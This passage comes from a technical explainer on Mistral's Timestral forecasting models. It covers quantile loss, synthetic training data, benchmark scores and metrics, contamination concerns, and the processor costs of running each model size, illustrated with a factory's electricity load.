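Suppose the network predicts 450 kW as the 0.9 quantile. If the load is 470 kW, 20 above the prediction, the loss is 0.9 × 20 = 18. If the load is 430 kW, 20 below, the loss is 0.1 × 20 = 2. Predictions that are too low are penalized nine times as heavily as predictions that are too high by the same amount, so training raises the prediction until outcomes below it are nine times as common as outcomes above it. That point is the 0.9 quantile. For the same reason, the factory should buy enough electricity to cover the 0.80 quantile of its load when a shortfall costs four times as much as a surplus. At level 0.5, both losses would be 10.

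The loss uses only one outcome per time step, which is enough because the balance emerges over many examples. It does not require the true quantile, which nobody can observe in real data. By the PFN argument, training with this loss gives the quantiles of the posterior predictive distribution at each step instead of the whole distribution.

Mistral averages the loss over the 21 levels and over all forecast steps with a recorded outcome, and uses no other training objective. It compares predictions and outcomes after rescaling, so a factory doesn't count more than an umbrella shop just because its numbers are larger. With the mean of 310 kW and standard deviation of 85 kW from the earlier example, the distance from 412 to 432 kW becomes 0.14. Because the rescaling flattens large values, the distance from 2,010 to 2,030 kW becomes only 0.012. The best prediction at each level is still the correct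 quantile, since rescaling doesn't change the order of the values. But a network of limited size will make some errors, and this loss penalizes errors on extreme peaks only lightly, so training does little to reduce them.

### How much synthetic data other models use

Synthetic data is common in this field, and its share has tended to grow. Petralia and colleagues give these figures for other models, where Chronos and TimesFM are the original versions:

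| Model | Synthetic share | What the synthetic series are |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos | 10% | Random curves from Gaussian processes, a generator called KernelSynth |
| TimesFM | 20% | Autoregressive and moving-average processes, seasonal patterns, trends and steps |
| TiRex | About a third | Series from an extended KernelSynth |
| Toto 2.0 | 57.5% of pretraining | Series from the generators of TempoPFN |
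| TempoPFN | 100% | Series from its own generators |
| Timestral | 100% of pretraining, undisclosed in post-training | Series from Mistral's generators |

Chronos-2 also relies heavily on synthetic data. Ansari and colleagues sampled single-series and multivariate tasks equally often, and all their multivariate data is synthetic, so at least half of the training tasks used synthetic data.

They also trained variants of Chronos-2 on only synthetic or only real data. The table below gives skill scores, the percentage by which a model's error is lower than that of the seasonal naive baseline. This baseline repeats the value from one season earlier. Error is measured as a scaled pinball loss. The fev-bench benchmark has 100 tasks, 68 of them with several related series, and Chronos Benchmark II has 27 tasks, mostly with short histories.

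| Training data | fev-bench | Chronos Benchmark II | GIFT-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real and synthetic | 46.9 | 45.8 | 50.1 |
| Synthetic only | 44.9 | 45.3 | 49.1 |
| Real only | 41.9 | 43.1 | 48.4 |

Leaving out all real data raised the error by 3.8% on fev-bench, 0.9% on Chronos Benchmark II and 2.0% on GIFT-Eval. Leaving out the synthetic data raised the error more on all three, although the synthetic corpus was smaller. It had roughly 22 million series and groups of series, while the real corpus had about 50 million series, which Ansari and colleagues produced by blending series from 23 public datasets.

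The comparison is not quite even because the real-only variant had no multivariate examples, which explains much of its drop on fev-bench. All three models also went through only the first training stage, so the scores don't show how much real data would add after long-context training. Still, the synthetic-only result is good evidence for Mistral's basic assumption that a network trained on no real measurements can forecast them almost as well as one trained on millions of real series.

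### Which ingredient makes Timestral accurate

Mistral credits Timestral's benchmark results to DHF, the handling of covariates, and the two-stage training with its synthetic corpus. The *Timestral* report has no ablation of any of these parts, in which one part is removed or replaced and the model is trained again. The benchmark scores are therefore evidence only for the method as a whole. All four model sizes use the same method, so comparing them doesn't show how much each part contributes either.

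The Chronos-2 experiments show that patch length can matter as much as millions of real training series, so it is easy to credit the wrong choice for a model's accuracy. On fev-bench, removing all the real data lowered the skill score from 46.9 to 44.9. Removing only the synthetic groups whose series depend on each other at the same time step had the same effect, as did lengthening the patches from 16 steps to 32.

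*TempoPFN* (Moroshan, Siems and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that data matters more than the type of network. Its model is a recurrent network with 40 million parameters, trained only on synthetic series. The researchers replaced the recurrent network with a 28-million-parameter Transformer and trained both on the same series for the same number of updates. On GIFT-Eval, the error of the whole forecast distribution (CRPS), relative to seasonal naive, was 0.577 for the recurrent network and 0.581 for the Transformer, a difference of 0.7%. Removing one of the generators of synthetic series and retraining raised the error by 2.4% to 26%, depending on the generator.

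The most valuable generator makes series that wander randomly but keep returning towards an average. In simplified form, each step is

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + θ(μ − yₜ) + σεₜ.

With θ = 0.1 and an average μ of 310 kW, a load of 410 kW tends to fall by 10 kW in the next step, plus or minus noise. Moroshan and colleagues let the average, the strength of the pull towards it and the noise drift or switch suddenly. Much real data behaves like this, and a network not trained on such data may forecast that a temporary deviation will last.

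The ranking of the other generators is less certain. A network trained only on CauKer, a generator that links random signals through cause-and-effect graphs, scored 0.600, better than the networks trained on nine of the ten reduced mixtures that still contained CauKer. Removing simple sine waves from a broad mixture is unlikely to do more harm than removing everything except CauKer, so the proportions of the mixture or chance differences between training runs probably affect these scores, though they would less easily explain a 26% increase.

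The swap does not prove that architecture is unimportant. It compared only two networks, neither of which used DHF, and only on single series. In TempoPFN, changing how the network represents positions in time raised the error by 15.5%, more than removing most generators did.

TempoPFN also forecasts poorly on data like the factory's. On GIFT-Eval's long-horizon forecasts of electricity use at 15-minute intervals, its error was 54% higher than that of TiRex, which had trained partly on real data. Moroshan and colleagues attributed this to a shortage of synthetic series with several overlapping seasonal cycles, and the factory's load has both a daily and a weekly cycle. Mistral may have filled this gap with better generators or with real electricity data in post-training, but its published description is too general to tell.

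*TAFSUT* is a closer match to Mistral's recipe, because Si Salem and colleagues also pretrained on synthetic series and then continued with real ones. Before training on real data, their model was the most accurate of the models they compared on GIFT-Eval and fev-bench that were trained only on synthetic data. Afterwards, it ranked fourth for point forecasts and fifth for whole distributions on GIFT-Eval among openly available zero-shot models, and eighth on fev-bench. The recipe is therefore good, but it isn't enough by itself to put a model at the top. Mistral must also have gained from better data, DHF, more computation or some combination.

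Falcon-2.0, which Xia and colleagues present in a 2026 paper on training regimes, casts doubt on whether DHF is essential for accurate medians. It processes its context bidirectionally and does not use DHF. In the GIFT-Eval scores that Petralia and colleagues collected, its point forecasts have an error only 1.3% higher than those of Timestral-209M. However, its CRPS is 9% higher, and worse than that of Timestral-5M. Two models can therefore be very similar in the middle of the distribution but differ considerably in its width. Under the PFN account, the cause may lie in the training data, but the two models differ in too many ways to tell from the scores.

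Timestral's lead could also come partly from training for many times longer than its rivals, but Mistral doesn't disclose its training compute. For comparison, Ansari and colleagues trained Chronos-2 on four NVIDIA A100 GPUs, and *Tiny-TSM* (Birkel, 2025) describes a 23-million-parameter model trained on synthetic data with one A100 in less than a week. Mistral also doesn't list the real datasets it used in post-training, so it's hard to check whether they overlap with the benchmarks.

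The missing experiments would not need much compute. Mistral could retrain the 5M or 28M model with Contiguous Patch Masking in place of DHF, or report the existing models' scores before post-training. Outsiders can't repeat the training because Mistral hasn't released the generators, but they could run an approximate test. TempoPFN's generators and training code are public, so another laboratory could train one small network with DHF and one with masking on the same synthetic series.

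## Choosing among the four sizes by accuracy

On three large public benchmarks, Timestral-123M's error is less than 1% higher than Timestral-209M's, Timestral-28M's is 2% to 4% higher, and Timestral-5M's is 4% to 9% higher. These figures are averages over many forecasting tasks, and the gaps between Timestral and the best competing models are often just as small. Choosing a size therefore requires knowing what the scores measure and how far to trust them.

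### Where the parameters are

The larger models use a longer vector for each token, more attention heads and more blocks. Parameter counts in this table are in millions:

| Model | Numbers per token | Blocks | Heads | Blocks, without attention between series | Attention between series | Embedding and quantile head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timestral-5M | 192 | 8 | 3 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 5.2 |
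| Timestral-28M | 384 | 12 | 6 | 23.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 27.8 |
| Timestral-123M | 640 | 20 | 10 | 106.7 | 10.2 | 5.6 | 122.6 |
| Timestral-209M | 768 | 24 | 12 | 184.0 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 209.3 |

Petralia and colleagues publish the dimensions and the totals in *Timestral*. The split into three parts is estimated from those dimensions, not counted from the released code. In Timestral-209M, an attention layer has 2.9 million parameters in five 768 × 768 tables: one each for queries, keys, values and the output, and one for a gate that scales the output. A feed-forward layer has 4.7 million in three 768 × 2,048 tables. The 24 blocks therefore have about 184 million parameters, and the six extra layers of attention between series add 17.7 million.

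The last part depends on the assumption that the embedding network and the quantile head each have a hidden layer four times as wide as a token. Under that assumption, the estimate matches all four published totals to the nearest 0.1 million, so it is probably close.

The quantile head produces 672 numbers per token in all four models. The embedding and the head take up about 19% of the parameters in Timestral-5M, but less than 4% in Timestral-209M. The part of Timestral-5M that finds patterns over time is therefore even smaller than the model's name suggests.

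### How the benchmarks score a forecast

A benchmark can't average errors in kilowatts with errors in umbrellas. The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) makes them comparable by dividing the average miss of the median forecast by a typical change from one season to the next in the same series:

MASE = (average of |yₜ − ŷₜ| over the horizon) / (average of |yₜ − yₜ₋ₘ| over the history),

where ŷ is the median forecast and *m* is the length of a season, 96 steps for the factory. The denominator is the average error that seasonal naive would have made in the past.

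Suppose the factory's load has differed from its value in the same quarter-hour of the previous day by 25 kW on average. If the model's median forecasts for the coming day miss by 15 kW on average, its MASE is 15/25 = 0.60. If seasonal naive misses by 30 kW on average that day, its MASE is 30/25 = 1.20. The benchmarks divide the model's MASE by that of seasonal naive, which gives 0.60/1.20 = 0.50, or half the error of seasonal naive.

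The combined ratio across tasks is the geometric mean of the individual ratios. If the ratios on two tasks are 0.50 and 0.80, the combined ratio is √(0.50 × 0.80) = 0.632, and the skill score is 100 × (1 − 0.632) = 36.8%. GIFT-Eval and TIME report the ratio, so lower is better, while fev-bench reports the skill score, so higher is better.

With a geometric mean, cutting the error by 10% counts the same on an easy task as on a hard one, but the score still depends on how good the baseline is. For example, GIFT-Eval and fev-bench both include daily traffic readings from Seattle. In the task lists that Si Salem and colleagues compiled, the season for these readings is one day on GIFT-Eval and seven days on fev-bench. The GIFT-Eval baseline therefore forecasts Monday from Sunday, while the fev-bench baseline forecasts it from the previous Monday. Because baselines can differ like this, scores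 from different benchmarks are not directly comparable.

GIFT-Eval scores the whole forecast distribution with an approximation of the CRPS, which averages doubled pinball losses over nine quantile levels from 0.1 to 0.9. If the factory's load at 18:00 is 430 kW, the median of 412 kW contributes 2 × 0.5 × 18 = 18, and the 0.80 quantile of 439 kW contributes 2 × 0.2 × 9 = 3.6. GIFT-Eval divides the total by the size of the outcomes, then by the seasonal naive forecast's score. The scaled quantile loss (SQL) on fev-bench uses the same nine levels but divides by the same denominator as MASE.

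Neither score uses the 0.01, 0.05, 0.95 or 0.99 quantiles. The factory needs these for alerts, so a good CRPS on GIFT-Eval is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate.

### What the four benchmarks contain

**GIFT-Eval** is the oldest of the four. Aksu, Woo and colleagues introduced it in *GIFT-Eval* (2024) because the field lacked a comprehensive benchmark. Each of its 97 configurations combines a dataset, a sampling interval and a horizon. Si Salem and colleagues count 28 source datasets and 55 dataset-interval pairs. All 55 pairs have a short horizon, and 21 also have a medium and a long one, for a total of 97. Three configurations cover electricity use at 15-minute intervals, the closest match to the factory's problem.

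TIME has 98 tasks from 39 datasets. According to *HART* (2026), a paper on a rival architecture, 50 of the tasks are short (with an average horizon of 30 steps), 24 are medium (122 steps), and 24 are long (367 steps).

**fev-bench** has 100 tasks and puts more weight on covariates, which are series that inform a forecast but are not forecast themselves. *fev-bench* (2025) criticises most general benchmarks for leaving out covariates, which are common in practice. Si Salem and colleagues count 42 tasks with covariates that change over time. In 30 of these, some of the covariates' future values are known in advance, as with a planned promotion.

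**IND-Eval** has 187 tasks from energy, manufacturing and transport. Its series tend to be sampled more often than those in the general benchmarks, and more of its tasks have several targets. Petralia and colleagues ran all 15 models in their comparison themselves and gave each dataset equal weight.

### The scores

These are the scores that Petralia and colleagues collected at the release in October 2026:

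| Model | Parameters | GIFT-Eval MASE | TIME MASE | fev-bench MASE skill | GIFT-Eval CRPS | TIME CRPS | fev-bench SQL skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timestral-209M | 209M | 0.6575 | 0.6262 | 39.49% | 0.4460 | 0.5223 | 50.39% |
| Timestral-123M | 123M | 0.6589 | 0.6277 | 39.19% | 0.4476 | 0.5253 | 50.18% |
| Timestral-28M | 28M | 0.6780 | 0.6382 | 37.27% | 0.4610 | 0.5344 | 48.42% |
| Timestral-5M | 5M | 0.7049 | 0.6518 | 34.54% | 0.4789 | 0.5445 | 46.19% |
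| t0-gamma | 256M | 0.6608 | 0.6370 | 37.99% | 0.4520 | 0.5340 | 49.42% |
| TimesFM-3 | 331M | 0.6668 | 0.6398 | 37.82% | 0.4557 | 0.5363 | 48.99% |
| Chronos-2 | 120M | 0.6978 | 0.6620 | 35.50% | 0.4854 | 0.5563 | 47.28% |
| Toto-2.0-2.5B | 2,500M | 0.6956 | 0.6419 | 32.54% | 0.4759 | 0.5394 | 44.42% |

The next table converts these results into each model's extra error relative to Timestral-209M. For fev-bench, the error is 100% minus the skill score.

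| Score | Timestral-123M | Timestral-28M | Timestral-5M | t0-gamma | TimesFM-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIFT-Eval MASE | 0.2% | 3.1% | 7.2% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| GIFT-Eval CRPS | 0.4% | 3.4% | 7.4% | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| TIME MASE | 0.2% | 1.9% | 4.1% | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| TIME CRPS | 0.6% | 2.3% | 4.3% | 2.2% | 2.7% |
| fev-bench MASE | 0.5% | 3.7% | 8.2% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| fev-bench SQL | 0.4% | 4.0% | 8.5% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

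If Timestral-209M missed the factory's load by 15 kW on average, the GIFT-Eval gaps would put Timestral-28M's average miss at about 15.5 kW and Timestral-5M's at about 16.1 kW. Timestral-123M would miss by 0.03 kW more than Timestral-209M, which is too little to notice. Even Timestral-5M keeps most of the improvement over seasonal naive, with a GIFT-Eval error 29.5% lower, compared with 34.3% lower for Timestral-209M.

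On GIFT-Eval, each doubling of the parameters between 28M and 123M lowered the MASE by about 1.3%. At that rate, going from 123M to 209M should have lowered it by 1.0%, but it fell by only 0.2%. Petralia and colleagues cite the improvement from 123M to 209M as a reason to train larger models, but the GIFT-Eval results give that argument little support.

Model size matters more on the industrial series in IND-Eval. Timestral-209M has a MASE of 0.646 relative to seasonal naive. Timestral-123M scores 0.663, which is 2.6% more error, and Timestral-28M scores 0.692, which is 7.1% more. The best outside model, t0-gamma, scores 0.697, which is 7.9% more error than Timestral-209M. The relative gap in CRPS is about the same, with t0-gamma at 0.469 and Timestral-209M at 0.435.

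This lead may come from the short sampling intervals, the related targets or the data used in post-training, but the scores don't separate their effects. Timestral's ability to read long histories doesn't explain it, because Petralia and colleagues limited every model to 4,096 steps of context, and t0-gamma accepts up to 8,192.

### Accuracy for a given number of parameters

Mistral's main claim for the family is that all four sizes lie on the Pareto front of accuracy against parameter count. A model is on the front if no other model is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. At release, the claim held for all six scores in the tables. Chronos-2, for example, is off the front because Timestral-28M is less than a quarter of its size and has lower error on every score.

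A small model can be on the Pareto front and still be less accurate than some larger ones. Timestral-5M, for example, has more error than Chronos-2 on three of the six scores. Even a very inaccurate model can be on the front if it is small enough. raws-labs' *TinyCast* has only 146,505 parameters and fits on a microcontroller. Its GIFT-Eval MASE is 0.774, while Timestral-5M's is 9% lower with about 35 times as many parameters.

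In the *Timestral* report, Timestral-5M beats Toto-2.0-2.5B on fev-bench, although the Toto model has about 480 times as many parameters. Much of this advantage probably comes from covariates. Si Salem and colleagues trained a separate adapter network that uses covariates to correct another model's forecasts. On the 42 fev-bench tasks with changing covariates, the adapter lowered the MASE of the 313-million-parameter Toto 2.0 model by 7.7% compared with that model's own covariate handling. Spread over all 100 tasks, a gain of that size would raise the model's skill score from 32.1% to about 34.3%, almost level with Timestral-5M's 34.5%. On GIFT-Eval, where few datasets have covariates, Toto-2.0-2.5B's MASE is 1.3% lower than Timestral-5M's, so a user without covariates shouldn't expect the smallest Timestral to beat the largest Toto.

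### Models released since October

Timestral's lead on fev-bench lasted about a month. In November, *Time Flies When You Parallelise* (2026) presented ci-proto, a family of five models with 3.5 to 167 million parameters. Like Timestral, they use attention between series, but they use a recurrent network along the time axis. The largest has the highest skill scores on fev-bench for both MASE and SQL. It is also smaller than Timestral-209M, so Timestral-209M is no longer on the benchmark's Pareto front.

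The five ci-proto models make up the entire front by average error across tasks, and the smallest of them has a lower average SQL than Timestral-28M. This average is arithmetic, so tasks with large errors count for more than they do in a skill score. Mistral used skill score for its claim. By that measure, all five ci-proto models are still on the front, but one of the smaller Timestral models might be on it too.

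Some of ci-proto's advantage may come from processing outside the network. For certain tasks, the developers forecast each series together with the seven others whose histories correlate best with it. They also added calendar information, replaced strongly trending series with their differences, and chose two constants using fev-bench's validation data. Timestral's own submission used a few such steps, including symmetric averaging. A user who runs either network without these steps could get a different ranking. The ci-proto paper reports benchmark scores only for fev-bench, so its results don't affect Timestral's position on GIFT-Eval, TIME or IND-Eval.

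H2O.ai's TimeH2O-v1 may be another model ahead of Timestral on fev-bench. Si Salem and colleagues compared their own model, TAFSUT, with 23 open-weight rivals task by task. On SQL, TAFSUT won least often against TimeH2O-v1, then ci-proto, then Timestral. This is only indirect evidence, because it doesn't compare TimeH2O-v1 with Timestral.

Timestral was probably still the most accurate open-weight zero-shot model on GIFT-Eval on 24 November 2026, the date of the leaderboard data that Si Salem and colleagues used. TAFSUT ranked fourth among 28 such releases, with a MASE of 0.6690. Timestral-209M, t0-gamma and TimesFM-3 all have lower errors, so they are the three models above TAFSUT if they all met the conditions for that list.

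### How much the ranking means

Timestral-209M leads t0-gamma by 0.5% in MASE on GIFT-Eval. The Forecasting Company had released t0-gamma two days earlier. Models from seven developers have a GIFT-Eval MASE between 0.6575 and 0.6733, a spread of 2.4%.

Some of these gaps may be due to chance. Si Salem and colleagues trained many variants of their network and tested five checkpoints saved at intervals during each run. Among the checkpoints of a control run, MASE typically had a standard deviation of 0.2% to 0.3% on a sample of GIFT-Eval and 0.4% to 0.6% on a sample of fev-bench. The gaps between Timestral-123M and Timestral-209M on these benchmarks are about that size. The larger model is ahead on every score, so it is probably a little better, but a second training run could change the margin or reverse it on some benchmarks.

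Win rates show whether a lead is spread over many tasks or comes from a few. A model's win rate against a rival is the share of tasks on which it has less error, with ties counting half. Petralia and colleagues report that Timestral-209M and Timestral-123M each have win rates above 50% against every rival they selected, on both metrics of all four benchmarks, so a few unusual datasets are unlikely to have produced the lead.

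A model can win on most tasks with only slightly lower average error. On fev-bench, TAFSUT's error by MASE is only 1.4% lower than Chronos-2's, but it wins on 65% of the tasks. However, with 100 independent tasks, two equally good models would often have win rates anywhere between 40% and 60%. Many of the tasks use the same dataset at different intervals or horizons, so they are not independent and the real uncertainty is larger. The fev-bench developers publish confidence intervals for this reason, but the *Timestral* report gives none.

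Mistral ranks Timestral, without ensembling, among 83 pretrained and zero-shot entries on GIFT-Eval, but the leaderboard also has other kinds of entry. *TW3Cast* (2026) describes a system that lightly fine-tunes several existing models and combines their forecasts using a fixed table of weights. When its developers added it to the 129 public entries of 14 September 2026, it came third by average rank on MASE.

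An agent can also choose among models or combine them. *Self-Evolving Time-Series Forecasting Agents with Episodic Memory and Online Policy Learning* (2026) presents one, FASE, and compares it with five single models, including Chronos-2 and TiRex-2. FASE's error was 0.1% to 2.5% lower than the best single model's on six of seven configurations of computer-system data. On a dataset of car-part sales, four of the five single models did better than FASE. A plain average of the five models was not the best choice on any of these eight configurations.

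Such systems may forecast better than any one network, but they need several models installed and run for each forecast, and TW3Cast also needs training data. Mistral's restriction is reasonable for someone who wants to run one small model on a CPU, but the phrase "state of the art" applies only within the restricted group.

**Overlap between training and test data.** A zero-shot score is too good if the model has trained on the test series, which can easily happen by accident because public collections share so many sources. Si Salem and colleagues had to build two collections of real training data, one for each benchmark, and tested each trained model only on its own benchmark. They left the M4 forecasting competition series and a well-known electricity dataset out of the GIFT-Eval collection, but could use both for fev-bench. They left M5 competition retail sales and Texas power grid data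 out of the fev-bench collection, but could use both for GIFT-Eval.

Timestral uses a single set of parameters for all benchmarks, so the undisclosed real data in its post-training would have to avoid all of these overlaps. IND-Eval is new, so its series are less likely to have been in common training collections, and Timestral's lead is largest on that benchmark. This is mildly reassuring, but forecasts of data recorded after the release would be better evidence.

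Training and test data can also overlap within a benchmark. Si Salem and colleagues found 38 pairs of GIFT-Eval configurations in which one configuration's official training data contained test values from the other at the same sampling interval. Data can also leak across different intervals. For example, adding up six consecutive 10-minute solar readings from one training set reproduces the hourly test values of another configuration. This overlap can inflate the scores of systems that fine-tune on GIFT-Eval's training data, but it doesn't affect models that never train on GIFT-Eval.

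Even the order of the tests can distort a score. Si Salem and colleagues let TAFSUT keep learning during the GIFT-Eval test, from the histories of up to 128 forecasts at a time. When all the histories in a group ended at the same moment, the MASE hardly changed, from 0.669 to 0.668. When they grouped forecasts in the benchmark's stored order, it fell to 0.568, because a later forecast's history often contained the values that an earlier forecast in the same group had to predict. This procedural error lowered the MASE by 15%, far more than the gap between any two leading models, so a sudden jump on a leaderboard is a reason to check the method before switching models.

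### Which size to use

If the factory uses a model with a 3% higher CRPS, buying the wrong amount of electricity should cost it roughly 3% more, provided its load behaves like the benchmark data. The factory's shortfalls cost four times as much as its surpluses, so the cost of buying the wrong amount is five times the pinball loss at level 0.80, and the CRPS averages such losses over nine levels.

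If a factory's forecast errors cost €50 a day with Timestral-209M, then based on the GIFT-Eval CRPS they would cost about €65 more a year with Timestral-123M, €610 more with Timestral-28M and €1,350 more with Timestral-5M. With only a few meters to forecast, the factory would save far less than €610 in processor time by using a smaller model, so it should use one of the two largest.

For other users, Timestral-123M is a sensible default. Timestral-209M takes about a third more computing time, which is worthwhile if the data are closely spaced readings from related machines, as in IND-Eval, or if the processor would otherwise be idle. Timestral-28M is the better choice when the processor time it saves is worth more than about 3% of the cost of forecast errors. Using Timestral-5M instead of Timestral-28M adds about 4% to that cost, so it makes sense mainly for very large numbers of low-value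 series or for devices with little memory.

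## Working out the processor time a forecast needs

Timestral takes 17 to 113 milliseconds on a server processor to forecast the factory's next day, depending on the size of the model. Processor time hardly matters for a handful of meters, but for 100,000 series, the number of processor cores the user has to pay for depends on the model's size. Long histories or many related series can multiply that number by ten or more.

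### Counting the arithmetic

Nearly all the work in a forecast consists of multiplying tokens by tables of parameters. For each token, the processor multiplies every parameter by a number and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. The day-ahead forecast has 67 tokens, 64 for the history and 3 for the horizon. Symmetric averaging doubles this to 134, because the model also forecasts the series with its signs reversed. The blocks of Timestral-209M have about 201.7 million parameters and those of Timestral-5M about 4.2 million, so the totals are

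134 × 2 × 201.7 million ≈ 54 billion operations for Timestral-209M,

134 × 2 × 4.2 million ≈ 1.1 billion operations for Timestral-5M.

This leaves out the embedding network, the quantile head and the comparisons between pairs of tokens. In Timestral-209M they add about 1 billion operations.

A single server core can do well over 100 billion of these operations per second, because its vector instructions apply one operation to many numbers at once. Language models need far more. One with 8 billion parameters takes 16 billion operations per token of text, so it passes 54 billion at its fourth token.

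Half of Timestral's arithmetic comes from the second pass that symmetric averaging requires. Petralia and colleagues don't report how accurate the forecasts are without it, so a user who wants to drop that pass has to test the effect on accuracy.

A model that forecasts patch by patch needs three passes for the same day. If it processes the whole history each time, the total is 64 + 65 + 66 = 195 tokens, compared with 67 in one Timestral pass. For a horizon of 1,024 steps, its 32 passes process 2,544 tokens, compared with 96 for Timestral. A KV cache, which stores the keys and values of earlier tokens, avoids most of this repetition. The total is then about the same as Timestral's, but the passes still have to run one after another.

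Sampling multiplies the work again. Suppose a patch-by-patch model draws 256 possible courses of the day, or paths, and processes their shared history only once. If the history takes 64 tokens and each path adds two, the total is 64 + 512 = 576 tokens. Pichler, Podest and colleagues (2026) report in *Time Series Foundation Models on the Edge* that Toto 1.0 draws 256 paths by default. They measured 1.6 joules for one path over one 64-step patch on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer, and estimated that the default uses 256 times as much, or about 400 joules.

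### Measured times on a server processor

The *Timestral* report gives these figures for a 96-step forecast from 2,048 steps of one series:

| Model | File size | One forecast, 8 threads | One forecast, 1 thread | Forecasts per second per core, in batches of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timestral-5M | 21 MB | 17 ms | 16 ms | 106 |
| Timestral-28M | 111 MB | 31 ms | 56 ms | 24 |
| Timestral-123M | 490 MB | 85 ms | 210 ms | 5.9 |
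| Timestral-209M | 837 MB | 113 ms | 345 ms | 3.5 |

The processor was an AMD EPYC 9454, a server model with 48 cores. The times cover the whole call to the released software, including symmetric averaging, and each latency is the median of 50 runs.

These times were measured with two settings, without which the models might run more slowly. The first is bfloat16, a number format that takes two bytes per parameter instead of four. It halves the memory for the parameters, to between 10 and 419 MB, and changed the forecasts by less than 0.2%, but a processor without bfloat16 instructions may gain no speed from it. The second is torch.compile, a PyTorch function that translates the network into faster code for the machine at hand. The translation happens when the program first runs the model, and Petralia and colleagues started timing only after a warm-up. A script that restarts for every forecast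 would repeat the translation each time, so the factory should keep the program running between forecasts.

Mistral's announcement gives different times for what seems to be the same task, also on 8 threads: 10 ms for Timestral-5M and 140 ms for Timestral-209M. The technical report's times are 70% longer for the smallest model and 19% shorter for the largest. The announcement also describes Timestral-28M as five times faster than Timestral-209M, but in the report it is 3.6 times faster. Neither source explains the difference. The announcement identifies the processor only as "a standard server CPU", whereas the report describes its test in full, so the report's figures are the better basis for planning.

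### Why extra threads don't speed up the smallest model

A thread is a stream of instructions that one core can run, so eight threads let up to eight cores work on a forecast at once. This cuts Timestral-209M's time from 345 ms to 113 ms, compared with 43 ms if the cores shared the work perfectly. Timestral-5M's time doesn't fall at all.

The steps have to run in order, layer after layer, so threads can share only the work within each step. In Timestral-5M, a typical step multiplies 134 tokens by a table of 192 × 192 parameters. This takes 10 million arithmetic operations, which one core can finish in about a tenth of a millisecond. Splitting the work among eight cores and waiting for the slowest can take as much time as it saves. In Timestral-209M, the same step uses a table of 768 × 768 parameters and needs 16 times as much arithmetic, so splitting the work is worthwhile.

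Each call also has fixed overhead, such as starting each operation and passing data between operations, which can take longer than the arithmetic in small models. A forecast from 128 steps of history uses 7 tokens per pass, while one from 2,048 steps uses 67. Petralia and colleagues found that the forecast from the longer history takes only about twice as long, despite needing nearly ten times the arithmetic. Pichler and colleagues saw the same pattern in other models. When they varied how many patches each model handled in a very short call, eight of nine configurations took no more than 1.35 times their fastest time.

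Forecasting many series is faster when each core processes its own batch than when several cores share each forecast. Eight cores working together on one Timestral-209M forecast at a time finish about 9 per second. When each core processes its own batches of 16, they finish 28 per second. For Timestral-5M, the rate rises from 59 to 848 per second. Batches help because 16 series share the fixed overhead of one call.

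If 32 separate programs each load their own copy of Timestral-209M, the parameters take up 13 GB of memory in total, even in bfloat16. Programs that share a single copy avoid this.

### From one factory to 100,000 series

The company in the earlier example, which has 3,000 meters, needs 3,000 forecasts every 15 minutes, or 3.3 per second. One core running Timestral-209M produces 3.5 per second, so a single core is just enough even for the largest model.

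A utility with 100,000 meters needs 100,000 / 900 = 111 forecasts per second. Dividing 111 by the rate per core gives the number of cores. The table also shows how many cores the utility would need if all the forecasts had to be ready one minute after the readings arrive, and how long an NVIDIA H100 takes for the same job:

| Model | Cores, 15 minutes allowed | Cores, 1 minute allowed | One H100, forecasts per second | One H100, time for 100,000 series |
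|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timestral-5M | 2 | 16 | 18,770 | 5 s |
| Timestral-28M | 5 | 70 | 10,730 | 9 s |
| Timestral-123M | 19 | 283 | 4,990 | 20 s |
| Timestral-209M | 32 | 477 | 3,650 | 27 s |

In the 15-minute column, Timestral-209M would keep the 32 cores busy 99% of the time, so a short interruption would leave a backlog that takes hours to clear. One EPYC 9454 has 48 cores, so a single processor could run the largest model for all 100,000 meters with about a third of its capacity to spare. This assumes that a core is as fast when the other 47 are busy as it was in the test. Petralia and colleagues don't say whether the other cores were busy during the test. Cores share memory and cooling, so each could be slower when all are busy, and the utility should run its own test before it orders hardware.

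Choosing a smaller model can save many cores but little money per series. Suppose a core costs €300 a year. Using Timestral-28M instead of Timestral-209M saves 27 cores, or €8,100, which is 8 cents per meter per year, but it raises the cost of forecast errors by about 3.4%, going by the CRPS on GIFT-Eval. The smaller model saves money overall only if the errors on a typical meter cost less than about €2.40 a year. For Timestral-123M, the same calculation gives a limit of about €10. Even at this scale, processor time is seldom a good reason to choose a small model if the forecasts inform decisions of any value. It is a better reason when forecasts are needed every few seconds, because the cost of the cores then rises with the number of forecasts.

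### When a GPU pays

At full load, an H100 forecasts as fast as about 180 CPU cores with Timestral-5M and more than 1,000 with Timestral-209M. It reaches these speeds by processing series in batches of 256, each of which takes 14 to 70 ms.

A GPU speeds up forecasting much less when there is only one series. Pichler and colleagues timed single short forecasts on an NVIDIA A40, an older data-centre GPU, and on the Raspberry Pi 5. The GPU ran the 22-million-parameter Toto 2.0 model only 7.6 times as fast as the Pi did. Each call involves so little arithmetic that most of a GPU's units are idle, and the factory would gain nothing noticeable from using one.

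Whether a GPU or CPU cores are cheaper for the utility depends on how it pays for the GPU. Suppose renting an H100 costs as much as renting 75 cores. If the utility has to rent the H100 around the clock, the GPU is cheaper once Timestral-209M has to forecast more than about 236,000 series every 15 minutes. For Timestral-5M, the break-even point is about 7 million series. If the utility can pay by the second, or already has a GPU with time to spare, the GPU is cheaper at far fewer series. Forecasting 100,000 series takes the GPU 27 seconds, which is 3% of each 15-minute interval, and 3% of the GPU's rent would pay for only two or three cores, far fewer than the 32 needed for the same work.

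A tight deadline can also justify a GPU. If the utility trades on the forecasts and needs all of them within a minute, Timestral-209M would need 477 cores, which would be idle for the other 14 minutes of each quarter-hour. One H100 would finish in 30 seconds. If the meters report at different times, the utility can spread the forecasts over the quarter-hour and stay with 32 cores.

### What makes a forecast more expensive

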